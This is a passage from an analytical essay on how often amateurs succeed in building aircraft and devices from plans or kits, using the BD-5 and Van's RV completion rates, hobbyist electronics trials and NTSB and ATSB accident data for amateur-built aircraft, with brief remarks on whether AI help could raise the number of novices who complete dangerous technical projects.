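Neither percentage measures how well people could follow Mignet's book. The estimates are rough, and a permit is not evidence that an aircraft flew well. More importantly, builders had a good reason to stop. According to Part 1 of Ingenium's article, most of the several hundred projects begun around the world were never finished, after the accidents and groundings had made people less enthusiastic. Some of these builders would surely have failed anyway for lack of skill, but we can't tell how many from the figures.

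Some amateurs clearly had enough skill. Edgar Davis built G-AEEH in a garage in Bath in about a year, with his fiancée helping with the fabric. He made his first short hop in November 1936 and a full circuit of the airfield two weeks later. He found the engine so weak that the aircraft needed firm ground and a fair breeze to take off, though if Wainfan is right, that weakness may have helped keep him safe.

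### The BD-5 and its missing engine

Mignet had sold a complete plan for a flawed aircraft, but the American engineer Jim Bede sold kits for the BD-5 before he had finished designing it. The aircraft was a tiny single-seater that looked like a jet fighter, with a snowmobile engine driving a propeller at the back. Bede began taking $200 deposits in February 1971, before the first prototype had flown, and estimated that a buyer would need 600 to 800 hours to build one.

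Olcott (1973) reported in *Bede Fever*, an article for Flying magazine, that about 4,300 people had ordered a BD-5, and that more than half had received some materials and so had paid the full price. Yet only one pilot had properly flown the aircraft, nobody had tested it in a spin, and the system connecting the engine to the propeller was not final. Engineers had already replaced the fibreglass body with a metal one, redesigned the tail more than once and changed the engine. Bede expected to ship engines that September and to see customers' aircraft flying by the end of the year.

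The engine never became reliable. The test pilot later said the team had broken every part of it on the test stand. Hirth, the engine's German maker, then went bankrupt, and a promising Japanese replacement came too late to save Bede's company. When bankruptcy proceedings ended in 1979, Bede agreed not to take deposits for any product for ten years, according to Kitplanes' *Promises, Promises*.

David Noland, who had never built an aircraft, bought a BD-5 kit and wrote about it for HistoryNet. His first boxes, in March 1973, contained parts for the tail and an airspeed indicator but no plans. The wing kit arrived a month later with excellent instructions. He built a good set of wings, a fuselage shell and part of the tail, then gave up in 1976 after 400 hours. He reckons he had done no more than a tenth of the work, which would put the whole job at 4,000 hours or more. Air Facts, an aviation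 journal, reports that some builders who finished spent up to 3,500 hours, more than four times Bede's upper estimate, though part of that time went into adapting engines that the aircraft had not been designed for.

Noland now thinks he lacked the skill and determination to finish even with all the parts. He may be right, but he never had all the parts, so he couldn't find out. Because parts were missing, the small number of BD-5s that flew is also a poor measure of how many buyers lacked skill. Kitplanes' *Beyond the Stats* names the loss of the Hirth engine, and the lack of a suitable replacement, as a major cause of the low number.

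The numbers themselves are uncertain:

- Kitplanes gives 3,000 kits sold and fewer than 150 aircraft flown, or under 5 percent.
- HistoryNet gives more than 3,000 buyers and an estimated 150 to 200 flown, or at most about 7 percent.
- Air Facts cites 5,100 kits shipped and up to 150 finished with piston engines, or about 3 percent.

Other accounts put the number completed at a few hundred. Part of the difference may come from what people count as a kit, since Bede never delivered a complete one, according to Noland.

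### Checking the 25 fatal crashes

Noland's article, first printed in Aviation History in May 2020, is also the source of the claim that 25 BD-5s crashed fatally, or 12 to 15 percent of all that flew. He credits the count to an "Aviation Safety Institute database" but doesn't list the accidents or say which years it covers. The percentages imply that between 25 / 0.15 ≈ 167 and 25 / 0.12 ≈ 208 aircraft flew. This is close to his own estimate of 150 to 200, so he probably calculated the percentages from that estimate. They are no more reliable than the figure for how many flew, which nobody seems to know.

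The count of 25 is more plausible than the percentage, though it conflicts with Noland's claim that almost as many BD-5s have killed their pilots as the 50 or so still airworthy. A reader of Air Facts reported finding 54 accidents and 20 deaths in NTSB records. Since the BD-5 has one seat, 20 deaths suggest about 20 fatal crashes, but the NTSB mainly covers the United States, so the worldwide total could be higher.

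Many of the BD-5 crashes happened on an aircraft's first flight. Of the first four home-built aircraft with the short wing, three crashed on their first take-off, killing their builders, and the fourth crashed on its first landing. Noland suspects poor workmanship in some BD-5s, but also heavier engines, which raised the stalling speed and may have upset the aircraft's balance. An error of a few inches in the centre of gravity was enough to matter.

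Another reader of Air Facts passed on a BD-5 owner's theory that some pilots died because they followed the instructions, which told them to practise by accelerating along the runway to take-off speed and then cutting the power. The propeller pushed from high on the aircraft, which held the nose down. Cutting the power made the nose jump up, and the aircraft left the ground with too little speed to fly. The reader admitted that nobody could know whether this was true.

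About 25 jet-powered BD-5s also flew, and Noland calls them by far the most successful version. This fits the view that the piston engine was the main problem, but many of the jets belonged to professional display pilots, who would probably have done better with any engine.

### Poor judgement and clumsy hands

Workshop practice helps a builder glue joints well, but it does little to help them notice that the finished aircraft will balance too far back. That takes knowledge of how aircraft behave. A novice usually lacks both the practice and the knowledge, and without the knowledge, a bad plan looks as convincing as a good one. Novices in hands-on trials similarly failed to spot wrong answers from AI.

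Experts can miss a bad design too. Burt Rutan, who later became a celebrated aircraft designer, was early in the queue for a BD-5 before Bede hired him to run its development. After seeing the testing from inside, he began to doubt that the company should be shipping kits, and he resigned in 1974. Buyers could not see the testing, and after the first prototype had proved wildly unstable and risen no more than a couple of feet, the company told them in its newsletter that it was pleased with the flight tests. Some of what looks like poor judgement by the buyers was therefore a lack of honest information.

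Once somebody has found a flaw in a design, it is also easier to correct in writing than a lack of hands-on skill. The Air League sent its report to every Flea owner it knew of, with advice on where to put the centre of gravity and how far the front wing should tilt. A builder could follow that advice without understanding the aerodynamics. Better instructions would have helped the BD-5's buyers much less, because they were waiting for an engine that nobody had yet made reliable.

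## How many builders finish

Nobody knows how many people who start building an aircraft finish it, because builders who give up have no reason to report it. Estimates of the share of projects that are abandoned range from about a quarter to three quarters.

The low estimate is that builders abandon 20 to 30 percent of projects. Lisa Turner, an engineer who advises amateur builders through the EAA, arrived at this "squishy" figure by asking long-established kit companies and other advisers (*The Top Five Project Killers*, 2023). The high estimate, up to three out of four projects, comes from the open-source aircraft project MakerPlane. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that finding without giving a method, and adds that it makes about 6,000 abandoned projects a year worldwide. The 6,000 is just three times the number of new aircraft registered each year, so it isn't separate evidence.

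The most detailed figures concern Van's Aircraft, whose kit names all begin with RV. The company numbers its tail kits, which builders usually buy first, and publishes a running total of first flights. Around 2012, in the owners' forum thread *RV build success rate*, Daniel S. asked other builders what his chances of finishing were, and several divided the number of first flights by the number of tail kits sold. One had just bought what seemed to be the 4,023rd RV-7 tail kit, and 1,147 RV-7s had flown, which is about 28 percent. The same calculation gave 34 percent for the RV-9. In an earlier thread, started by Captain Avgas in 2007, a builder recalled that Van's had given a completion rate of 26 percent for its best model, the RV-6, supposedly the highest rate in the industry.

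Many of the kits that weren't flying were still under construction, so even if only 26 to 34 percent are flying, that does not confirm MakerPlane's claim that builders have abandoned the rest.

### What the percentages leave out

Van's stopped selling the RV-6 kit plane in 2001, after about 6,000 tail kits, so its completion rate could only rise after that. By 2012 builders had flown 2,461 RV-6s, or 41 percent of the kits sold. Another 18 were first registered in the US in 2019, according to AVweb's *Where Have All the Homebuilts Gone?*.

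For a model still on sale, the rate looks low even if nobody quits. Suppose a company sells the same number of kits every year for T years, and every buyer takes L years to build one. The share flying is then

(T − L) / T

If a kit has sold at a steady rate for ten years and takes five years to build, only 50 percent of the kits sold will be finished so far, even if every buyer eventually finishes. If sales are growing, the share is lower because more of the kits were sold recently.

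Perhaps half of Van's tail kits eventually become aircraft. One builder on the forum suggested estimating the share by dividing the number flying today by the number of kits sold one typical building time ago. Builders passed on totals that allow a rough calculation. Van's had sold over 15,000 tail kits by the summer of 2005, and a little over 7,000 RVs had flown by about 2012, which gives 47 percent. It had sold around 18,000 tail kits by about 2012, and over 10,000 RVs were flying by 2020, which gives 56 percent. Some of those aircraft came from kits sold after the earlier date, which makes the percentages a little too high, but some of the older kits still unfinished at the later date will also fly.

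Tail kits are also an odd thing to count because they cost a small part of what the whole aircraft does. One builder called the tail kit a "trial marriage". Another bought a partly built tail, distrusted the workmanship, and bought a new one, so two tail kits were sold for at most one aircraft. In *Total Kits Sold?*, a 2020 thread on the same forum, TXFlyGuy asked for the true completion rate, and a builder with long experience of RVs said that wing kits are a better guide because they cost so much more.

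Builders also sell unfinished kits. Captain Avgas counted 29 part-built RVs for sale on the forum in 30 days in 2007, and a similar count in 2012 found 38. He argued that beginners want to know their own chance of finishing, and that it is no comfort to them if a stranger buys the kit at a discount and finishes it. One participant in the 2020 thread guessed that about 90 percent of Van's kits will eventually fly, but that only about 30 percent of first buyers will finish their own. He got the 30 percent by counting advertisements, which is a poor method because one kit can be for sale several times.

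Honest answers about how many builders finish can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company has sold 1,000 kits, and 100 buyers never began. Of the other 900, 220 have finished, 250 are still building, and 250 gave up but kept the parts. The remaining 180 sold their projects to new owners, who have finished 80 and are still working on 100.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
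| How many of the kits sold are flying? | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| How many of the projects begun are flying? | 300 / 900 | 33% |
| How many of the projects begun lie abandoned? | 250 / 900 | 28% |
| Leaving out projects still under way, how many became aircraft? | 300 / 550 | 55% |
| Of the first buyers who began and have since finished or given up, how many gave up? | 430 / 650 | 66% |

So Turner's figure of a quarter abandoned and the forum's figure of 28 percent flying could both be true of the same kits. MakerPlane's figure of three quarters could also be roughly true if it refers to first buyers, but it can't be checked without a method. First buyers matter most for judging what a stranger can build from instructions, because later owners add their own money, patience and skill to a project.

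Estimates also depend on which builders the estimator knows. A builder with 20 years in the RV community knew about 40 people who had committed to a project, and only about five had given up. Builders who know others probably get more help than those working alone with a tail kit. Turner's figure may be low for the same reason, since advisers mostly meet builders who ask for advice.

Even the number of finished aircraft is uncertain. Kitplanes dropped manufacturers' completion figures from its printed buyer's guide, mainly because the figures had always been suspect. The FAA register included aircraft that no longer existed. After the FAA began requiring owners to renew their registrations, about a quarter of the amateur-built aircraft dropped off the register between 2010 and 2013, although just as many were flying as before. AVweb puts new completions in the United States at an average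 of about 1,000 a year.

### Why builders stop

Building an aircraft takes so long that much can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the work. *Amateur-built and experimental aircraft* (2009), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau survey of owners in Australia, reports median build times of 3,000 hours from plans, 2,450 from an ordinary kit and 1,235 from a quick-build kit. The slowest build took over 11,000 hours. The survey covered only owners of flying aircraft, so these figures exclude builders who never finished.

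At eight hours a week, 3,000 hours of work takes a little over seven years and 1,235 hours takes about three. Suppose that each year brings a 10 percent chance of something that ends the project, such as a divorce or a lost job. Then about 47 percent of the plans builders would finish (0.9 to the power 7.2), compared with about 73 percent of the quick-build owners (0.9 cubed). Everyone in this example has the necessary skill, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in build time. Such events would hardly affect a three-week project.

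Builders on the forum describe many such events. One man's marriage of 30 years ended after he decided to build against his wife's objections. Another man fell ill after finishing the tail and wings and found a buyer for the aircraft. The buyer backed out at the last minute, and the builder then decided to finish it. Money tends to run out late in the build. An RV-7 builder had to pay for the engine, propeller and avionics (the electronic instruments and radios) about three years in, and called this as big a hurdle as the building. Another builder had completed most of the metalwork on an RV-9A, but his life had changed since he began, and he sold it. He then bought a flying RV-7 for less than finishing the RV-9A would have cost.

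Better instructions would do little for any of these people, except perhaps by giving them a realistic budget at the start. They also would not have supplied the BD-5's missing engine.

AI systems could do more about discouragement. Turner gives five reasons why builders quit: overconfidence, working alone, poor planning, bad time management, and not caring enough about the aircraft. She describes a builder called Tom, whose house and garage were so full of parts that she could hardly get in. He had the money, the tools and the manuals, but after a year he did not know what to do next. She helped him make a plan with time goals, and he flew the aircraft a few years later. An AI system could plausibly give this kind of help, though Tom also had a person who came to the house. It would be less useful to another builder, whose aircraft was 95 percent complete after six years and who had everything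 he needed except motivation, though he did eventually finish.

Lack of skill stops some people or sets them back. One builder on the forum was looking for a second-hand RV-9 tail because his own elevators, the movable parts of the tail, had not turned out well. Clearer instructions might prevent some mistakes, but an unskilled builder will still ruin some parts. Skill may also matter more than builders admit. One participant suspected that people who have enjoyed being known for building an aircraft will explain quitting with the reason that hurts their pride least.

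The completion rate therefore can't measure how much a lack of tacit skill keeps people from finishing. Some builders quit because they couldn't do the work, others because they could no longer afford it or got bored, and nobody seems to have surveyed enough of them to separate the groups. In the Australian survey, about 78 percent of the builders rated their access to information as very good or excellent. This might mean that good information helps people finish, but those who quit might have rated their access just as highly.

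### How a kit replaces skill

Early amateur builders had to do everything themselves, including welding, fabric work and wiring. Marc Cook, who has built two aircraft, writes in Flying's *Ultimate Issue* that manufacturers have taken over the hardest parts of the work since the 1970s. Professionals with the right tools now make every component that is critical to flight.

For example, builders of the early RV-6 had to position the parts and drill the rivet holes in exactly the right places. Modern kits have matching holes punched in both parts, so the parts line up only one way. For a while, builders still had to assemble a large section, drill the holes to their final size, take everything apart to remove the rough edges, and reassemble it for riveting. Van's now punches the holes at their final size, so the builder checks the fit and the edges and starts riveting.

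Matched holes remove a manual skill and also make errors easier to find. With them, Cook says, "You're either way off or right on." Without them, a builder may drill a hole slightly off and still get the part to go together, leaving a crooked wing.

Teenagers have built dozens of RV-12s in group programmes, such as one run by an EAA chapter in Florida. They had adults to guide them, so their success shows how much a good kit and supervision can do together, but it is weak evidence of what a teenager could do alone with a drawing. The RV-3 comes from the same company as the RV-12, but its design dates from the early 1970s, and a builder told Kitplanes that it is still very much a scratch-building project even as a kit.

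Kits shift skilled work from the builder to the factory, and the factory is expensive. Kit companies told Cook that replacing a destroyed plant would cost between $5 million and $15 million, and that starting without a design might cost twice that. Companies invest this much because they expect to sell many kits openly. Anyone building a machine that no company sells as a kit has to make accurate parts or find another way to get them.

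An easier kit also changes who buys it. Kerry Fores, who worked for 21 years at the kit maker Sonex, mostly supporting builders, writes in Kitplanes that as the Sonex kit became more complete, it attracted less-skilled builders. He says people who worked from plans needed less help because they knew what they were taking on. They could also easily fix a part they had spoiled, while a kit buyer had to order an expensive replacement. In the 2007 forum thread, one builder reported seeing more of Van's quick-build kits than standard kits stalled in garages. Another suggested that the promise of saving time may attract people who are less motivated than they think.

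An easier aircraft kit can improve every builder's chance of success without raising the completion rate, because it can also attract less skilled builders. Suppose 100 skilled people buy a difficult kit and 60 finish it. The company releases an easier version, and 80 of the next 100 skilled buyers finish. The new version also attracts 100 beginners who would never have tried the old one, and 30 of them finish. The completion rate falls from 60 to 55 percent, but the number of finished aircraft rises from 60 to 110. When the concern is misuse of a technical plan, the number of successes matters more than the completion rate. If AI systems make a dangerous project look manageable to more people, that number can rise even if most of the newcomers fail.

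### Electronics and open designs

In *Crossed Wires*, Booth, Stumpf and colleagues (2016) asked 20 hobbyists to build a small device that lights one, two or three lamps as a temperature sensor warms up in the user's fingers. The hobbyists had to connect seven components to an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, and write a short program. Six of the 20 succeeded. The task takes 45 minutes, so the failures can't be explained by engine prices or years of family life.

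The participants were experienced, averaging almost 11 years of programming and nearly seven of electronics, and they could search the internet freely. Their ratings of their own expertise did not predict who would succeed. They had only a sheet describing what the device should do, not full instructions, so the trial doesn't measure how well people follow a plan. Some who failed would probably have succeeded with more time.

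Participants made about twice as many errors in the program as in the circuit, but circuit faults stopped ten of the fourteen who failed, while program faults stopped only three. Some participants left out the resistors that limit the current through the lamps. The lamps still lit, but they drew so much current that the temperature readings became erratic, which looked like a problem with the sensor or the program. None of the five people who made this mistake fixed it. Five participants did not realise that their fault was in the circuit and tried to fix it by changing the program, and four of them added new errors. One said "It's just unpredictable in the world" and gave up on the readings.

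Reversing the sensor's power connections was an easier mistake to fix. Four people did this, which briefly made the sensor hot enough to burn their fingers, and all four found the fault. One of the less experienced participants succeeded by building and testing the sensor and a single lamp separately before combining them. Instructions can build in this habit. The tutorials in *ElectroTutor* (2018) include a test at every step, so the user has to check the wiring before going on.

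Without such checks, beginners often need help from another person. Marka, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end test of open-source hardware documentation developed in large collaboration/team settings*, gave school and university students the public documents for circuit boards that help keep time at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The students, who had no practical experience, tested existing boards but didn't make any. Both teams completed the tests, but only because a supervisor who knew the equipment helped them. For instance, they searched the board for a flashing "soft LED" mentioned in the manual, which was actually on the computer screen. When students asked manufacturers for quotations, every company that provided one wanted to replace parts that were out of stock or discontinued, and the students often couldn't tell whether the replacements would work.

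The skill a design requires can depend on where it is built. In *Designing for replicability*, Omer, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) built the same open-source 3D printer in Hamburg and then in Muscat, Oman. In Hamburg, shops delivered the metal parts already cut to size, so the builder didn't need to know how to make them. He learned to solder from online videos and practice. In Muscat, nobody sold the aluminium sections for the frame, and shipping would have nearly tripled their cost. The host workshop welded a frame from local steel instead, but it warped even though the workers knew how to weld. The researchers then redesigned the frame to use bolts, which meant making 31 brackets and drilling 370 holes.

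The builder finished both printers he attempted, but he was an engineer, and by the second attempt he had already built one and written the manual that the original design lacked. A novice in Muscat with the same files would have been stuck at the missing aluminium, before assembly began.

Beyond such cases, nobody seems to have counted how often people succeed in building open designs. Antoniou, Pinquié and colleagues (2021) found little or no earlier research on the question in *Identifying the Factors Affecting the Replicability of Open Source Hardware Designs*. They interviewed 15 people who run or build such projects and collected 30 survey responses. They concluded that builders need a parts list and assembly instructions, but also need to know why the designer made certain choices and what tends to go wrong. Twelve survey responses touched on whether the documents contain enough information,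 and only one on the builder's knowledge and skills. Skill may matter less than one would think, or experienced makers may no longer notice their own.

The rush to design cheap ventilators in the spring of 2020 could have been a large natural experiment in building from written plans. *The Great Ventilator Rush* mentions an evaluation that tracked 116 open-source efforts around the world and was far from complete. Pearce (2020), in *A review of open source ventilators for COVID-19 and future pandemics*, found that the properly tested designs lacked full documentation, while the fully documented ones had undergone only basic testing, if any. A stranger therefore had no full set of plans for a properly tested machine. In Make:'s *Ranking Open Source Ventilators* (2020), people who kept a public list of the projects said the problem was "90% testing and 10% design".

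Many of the projects later stopped or ceased to publish their work, according to HackerNoon's *Humanitarian Engineering*. Most of these teams were designing a machine rather than copying one, and some may have stopped because hospitals no longer needed it, so this doesn't show how often builders fail. Medtronic released the design files for one of its commercial ventilators, and people accessed them more than 90,000 times within weeks. That is the closest thing to a count of would-be builders, though Pearce expected that only mass manufacturers would ever build the machine.

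## What goes wrong when a finished aircraft flies

Amateur-built aircraft crash more often than comparable factory-built ones, mainly because the engine fails or the pilot loses control. They seldom break up in the air. A builder who gets as far as flying is past the stages where many projects stop, but still has to find the remaining errors and pilot the aircraft.

The NTSB's 2012 study is the fullest account of these accidents, though it describes aircraft that flew more than a decade ago. It drew on investigations of the 2011 accidents and on the EAA's survey, which produced 4,923 usable responses. The NTSB also compared accident records from 2001 to 2010 with those of similar factory-built aircraft, and its staff talked to FAA officials, kit makers, builders and owners' clubs.

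### How often they crash

In 2010, amateur-built aircraft had 21.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, of which 5.3 were fatal. The NTSB's comparison group, which was single-engine piston aeroplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders on personal or business flights, had 9.5, of which 1.6 were fatal. The gap was wider over the whole decade. The NTSB puts the accident rate for amateur-built aircraft in that period at 2.5 to 3 times that of the comparison group, and the fatal accident rate at about four times.

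Per aircraft, amateur-built aircraft have nearly twice as many accidents as the factory-built comparison group, and 2.5 to 3 times as many fatal ones. The gap is wider per hour flown because amateur-built aircraft fly less, about 42 hours each in 2010 against 58 for the comparison group. The true hourly gap may be wider still, because the NTSB thinks it probably undercounted the hours flown by factory-built aircraft, which would make their accident rate look too high.

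The table shows how common some types of accident were from 2001 to 2010. The last column is a rough estimate of how much more often each type happened to amateur-built aircraft per flight hour. It is the ratio of the two shares multiplied by the overall ratio, which is between 2.5 and 3.

| Type of accident | Share of amateur-built accidents | Share of comparison accidents | Rough ratio per flight hour |
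|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 23.2% | 14.0% | 4 to 5 |
| Loss of control in flight | 23.1% | 13.7% | 4 to 5 |
| Failure of another system or part | 9.4% | 4.8% | 5 to 6 |
| Fuel problems | 9.8% | 10.9% | 2 to 3 |
| Collision with objects or terrain | 11.7% | 18.1% | 1.5 to 2 |
| Loss of control on the ground | 10.5% | 17.0% | 1.5 to 2 |
| Weather | 1.6% | 4.9% | about 1 |

Amateur-built aircraft have a worse record than factory-built ones, especially in mechanical failures and control in the air. Weather accidents are about as frequent in both groups, probably because fewer amateur-built aircraft are certified to fly in cloud.

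The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found similar results in *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013), a study of 212 accidents to single-engine amateur-built aeroplanes between 1988 and 2010. On private flights, these aeroplanes had 4.93 accidents per 10,000 hours, against 1.45 for factory-built ones. Their rate of accidents that killed or seriously injured somebody was more than five times as high. Loss of engine power was nearly five times as frequent in accidents per hour, and loss of control just over four times as frequent, which is close to the rough American ratios.

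The ATSB also matched the 212 accidents with 548 accidents to factory-built aeroplanes of similar weight per unit of wing area, similar landing energy and, where possible, similar use and landing gear. Mechanical trouble preceded about half of the amateur-built accidents but only 27 percent of the factory-built ones. The matching makes it less likely that faster or heavier designs explain this difference. The comparison cannot show why amateur-built aircraft crash more often, because every aircraft in both groups had crashed.

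The accident records of amateur-built aircraft have improved in both Australia and the United States. On private flights in Australia, their accident rate fell from 6.5 per 10,000 hours in 1988–1999 to 3.3 in 1999–2010, while the rate for factory-built aircraft fell from 1.7 to 1.2. Kitplanes reported that fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft in the United States fell from 51 in fiscal 2014, which ended that September, to 40, 33 and then 27 in the following three years.

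The annual totals have improved little since then. The EAA counted 39 fatal accidents in fiscal 2022 and 28 in fiscal 2023. *Latest figures show drop in fatal accidents in experimental aircraft* (General Aviation News, 2024) gave an initial count of 29 for fiscal 2024, and the EAA reports 29 again for fiscal 2025. The EAA is correct that the total has fallen by more than 25 percent over ten years, but all of that fall had happened by 2017. With about 30 accidents a year, chance alone will often move the total by five or six, so even the jump to 39 may mean little. The EAA also says that flying hours have increased. If so, the fatal accident rate per hour has fallen more than the totals have.

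GAJSC (2026), a joint safety committee of the FAA and the aviation industry, estimated 0.52 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of general aviation flying in fiscal 2026, up to 24 August. General aviation is roughly all civil flying except by airlines and charter companies. The rate is well below the year's target of 0.91, but amateur-built aircraft do only a small part of this flying, so we can infer little about them from it.

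Accidents in amateur-built aircraft are also somewhat more likely to be fatal. According to AVweb, 24.3 percent were fatal from 1998 to 2017, compared with about 18 percent in general aviation overall.

### Engines that stop and pilots who lose control

The 224 accidents in 2011 involved 227 amateur-built aircraft, because three were collisions between two such aircraft. Fifty-four accidents were fatal, and 67 of the 300 people on board died. When the NTSB published its study, it had not yet determined the probable cause of about 40 percent of the accidents, so the breakdown below is partly provisional.

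Engine failure was the most common type of accident. It involved 57 aircraft, and eight of the accidents were fatal. Some engines failed because of small mistakes in fitting parts. One builder had badly installed a coolant hose on a new car engine, which overheated. In another aircraft, a misplaced hose clamp wore through an oil line. Loose or cross-threaded spark plugs caused two accidents, but amateurs were not necessarily to blame, because a certified mechanic had overhauled one of the engines and a factory had reconditioned the other. In many cases, investigators could establish only that the engine had lost power.

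Builders can choose unusual engines, which seems to raise the risk of engine failure. Converted car engines accounted for 23 percent of the engine failures but powered only 15 percent of the aircraft in accidents. Kitplanes similarly found that more than two thirds of the accidents from mechanical engine trouble involved engines other than traditional Lycoming and Continental aircraft engines or their copies. A kit's instructions may give little help with an engine the kit maker never intended for the aircraft.

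Loss of control killed more people. It was the main event in 44 percent of fatal amateur-built accidents from 2001 to 2010, compared with 30 percent in the comparison group. Half of the loss-of-control accidents in 2011 happened on take-off or early in the climb, often because the pilot was flying too slowly or climbing too steeply. One of these pilots was a 64-year-old student on the first flight of a tailwheel aircraft he had built. He had never flown a tailwheel aircraft before. The tail rose faster than he expected, and he pitched the nose up, stalled and lost control.

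Loss of control in flight also kills people in aircraft that aren't home-built. *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it accounted for 44 percent of deaths in fixed-wing general aviation from 2016 to 2025.

General flying experience gave limited protection. In the American accidents of 2001 to 2010, pilots of amateur-built aircraft had a median of 1,000 flying hours, compared with 810 in the comparison group, but a median of only 61 hours in the type of aircraft that crashed, compared with 152. The ATSB found the same pattern. It also found that the owners of amateur-built aircraft it surveyed had a median of 200 hours in such aircraft, while accident pilots had only 34 hours in the type they crashed. These two figures measure slightly different things, but the difference is large.

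Lack of practice with the aircraft explains mechanical accidents less well. Australian pilots whose accidents began with a mechanical problem had about as much experience with their type of aircraft as the other accident pilots. Lack of practice may still affect what happens after something fails. Among Australian accidents that involved a loss of engine power, pilots lost control in 14 percent of those in amateur-built aircraft and 4 percent of those in factory-built aircraft.

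Structural failure was uncommon in both studies, which is reassuring for people who doubt that an amateur can make a strong wing. But there are at least three possible reasons for it. Kit makers now produce many of the critical parts. Kits and plans also usually specify the structure most fully, whereas the NTSB often linked equipment failures and building problems to decisions made by individual owners or builders. And some people who would have built a weak wing probably never finished one.

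### The first flight and the first 40 hours

Ten of the accidents in 2011 happened on the first flight of a newly built aircraft. Seven were aeroplanes and three were gyroplanes, which have an unpowered rotor instead of wings. Seven of the ten were built from kits and three from plans. The builder flew nine of them, and a flying instructor hired for the test flew the tenth. Two had never been registered, so no inspector had issued them a certificate.

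Eight of the ten accidents happened during or just after take-off. Across all ten, three pilots lost control in the air and one on the ground, two aircraft hit something during take-off, two lost engine power, and one had another mechanical failure. The NTSB classed the remaining accident as "other".

The instructor's accident shows how little an inspection before a flight may reveal. He had looked over the aircraft, a small wooden Volksplane, and its paperwork, and thought the plane was fit to fly. The take-off was sluggish, the left wing felt heavy, and the engine slowly lost power. He tried to turn towards another runway but stalled at treetop height and hit a barn, escaping with minor injuries. The owner later took the engine apart and found nothing wrong, and the NTSB never established why it had lost power.

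Calculating the risk of a first-flight accident requires the number of aircraft that flew for the first time. Ron Wanttaja, who studies homebuilt accidents, explained in Kitplanes that the growth of the aircraft register doesn't provide this number, because hundreds of old aircraft drop off the register each year. He estimates that from 1998 to 2006, about one in 130 new homebuilts had a reportable accident on its first flight. The ten accidents in 2011 suggest a similar risk of about one in 100, if American builders finish about 1,000 aircraft a year.

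In 2010, amateur-built aircraft had one accident for every 4,700 hours of flying. If a first flight lasts an hour, it is about 35 to 45 times as risky as an average hour. About 99 percent of first flights still end without a reportable accident, so people who finish an aircraft and decide to fly it are usually right that it will fly.

The test period that follows is also dangerous. In the body of its study, the NTSB counts 34 accidents in this period for 2011, eight of them fatal. The summary gives 32, but 34 is probably right, since the detailed breakdowns and a later letter to the FAA use it. The pilot was alone in 32 of the accidents, which may be where the summary's figure came from. Engines failed in 11 accidents and pilots lost control in ten, including four of the fatal ones. The median pilot had 1,000 hours of total experience but only four in the make and model being flown.

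In records from the previous decade, 9 percent of the 1,622 amateur-built aircraft with known flying hours had accidents within their first ten hours, and 18 percent within their first 40, so the danger continued past the first ten hours. The ten-hour figure for factory-built aircraft was 0.3 percent, but the comparison is unfair because few of them are new and professionals have already tested the design.

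As a rough estimate, a thousand new aircraft a year flying 40 hours each account for 40,000 hours, about 5 percent of all amateur-built flying. If 18 percent of accidents happen in those hours, each is about four times as risky as a later hour. Yet without these early accidents, amateur-built aircraft would still be a little over twice as risky as factory-built ones, compared with 2.5 to 3 times overall. The ATSB also found that even after the first 40 hours, mechanical trouble caused 46 percent of amateur-built accidents, against 27 percent of factory-built ones.

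### Plans against kits, and builders against buyers

In 2011, plans-built aircraft made up about the same share of the aircraft in accidents as of those in the survey. If plans produced much worse aircraft than kits, their share of the accidents should have been higher. Of the 102 aircraft in accidents that the owner had built, 82 came from kits, 19 (19 percent) from plans and one from the builder's own design. In the survey, plans-built aircraft were also 19 percent of those that owners had finished building. Among aircraft bought second-hand, plans-built aircraft were 39 of the 125 in accidents and 357 of the 1,151 in the survey, or 31 percent of each.

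This is weaker evidence than it appears that plans-built and kit-built aircraft are equally safe. The first comparison has only 19 accidents, so owner-built aircraft from plans could be anywhere from about 40 percent safer to 60 percent more dangerous than those from kits. In the test period, nine of the 34 accident aircraft were plans-built, which is more than their share of the fleet, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

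The comparison also doesn't account for hours flown. If plans-built aircraft fly less, an equal share of accidents means a higher risk per hour. The survey was voluntary, and the EAA and Van's Aircraft promoted it, so kit builders and active club members may be overrepresented. The plans-built aircraft in the survey also tended to be simpler. A quarter had one seat, compared with 4 percent of the kit-built ones, and 80 percent had the simplest kind of propeller, compared with 37 percent. Simpler aircraft might be safer regardless of who built them.

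The comparison includes only finished aircraft, which is its most important limit. Someone who makes every part from raw material has had more practice, and more chances to give up, than someone who assembles a quick-build kit. Builders who finish from plans could therefore be unusually capable, which would hide the disadvantage of plans. The accident record does not show that plans lead to worse aircraft once they fly, but it also does not measure how likely an average person is to finish an aircraft from plans.

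The difference between people who built their aircraft and people who bought one is clearer. Buyers owned 55 percent of the aircraft in the 2011 accidents but were only 24 percent of survey respondents. At face value, an aircraft owned by a buyer is about three times as likely to have an accident as one still owned by its builder. The true ratio could be much lower if buyers were less likely to answer a survey aimed largely at builders, and the NTSB did not think its data could settle whether buyers were at greater risk.

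In 2011, 14 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft, four more than on the first flights of new aircraft. Somebody had already flown nearly all of these used aircraft successfully. One that crashed in Ohio had flown for more than 1,100 hours in total, but its new owner had apparently not flown it in the 11 months since he bought it. A witness saw it roll from side to side just above the runway before it climbed, banked sharply and fell into trees. Having a working machine does not give a person the skill to operate it. Builders at least know how their aircraft's systems fit together, while a buyer may not even get a flight manual, because nobody checks that the builder has written one.

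### How building errors survive

An error can stay in an aircraft for years if the aircraft still works. Accident investigators found that one RV-12 had flown for three years with incorrectly installed control pushrods. Photographs from 2019 showed the mistake, and anyone who carefully compared them with the correct arrangement could have noticed it, but each uneventful flight gave people less reason to check.

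Backups can also hide errors. The ATSB describes a Rand KR-2 whose main landing gear had two mechanical latches. One had never engaged because of incorrect rigging. The other held the gear until a heavy landing in 1990 made it slip, and the gear collapsed. The pilot was hurrying back because of an oil leak, which he traced to a fitting that somebody had assembled wrongly before he bought the aircraft. The builder of an RV-6A had added a supercharger, which forces more air into the engine, and a bypass in case it failed. The supercharger seized just after take-off in 2007, and the bypass was too small to give the engine enough power to hold height.

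The test period catches some errors much better than others. Suppose a fault has the same chance p of showing itself in every hour of flight. The chance that it stays hidden for 40 hours is

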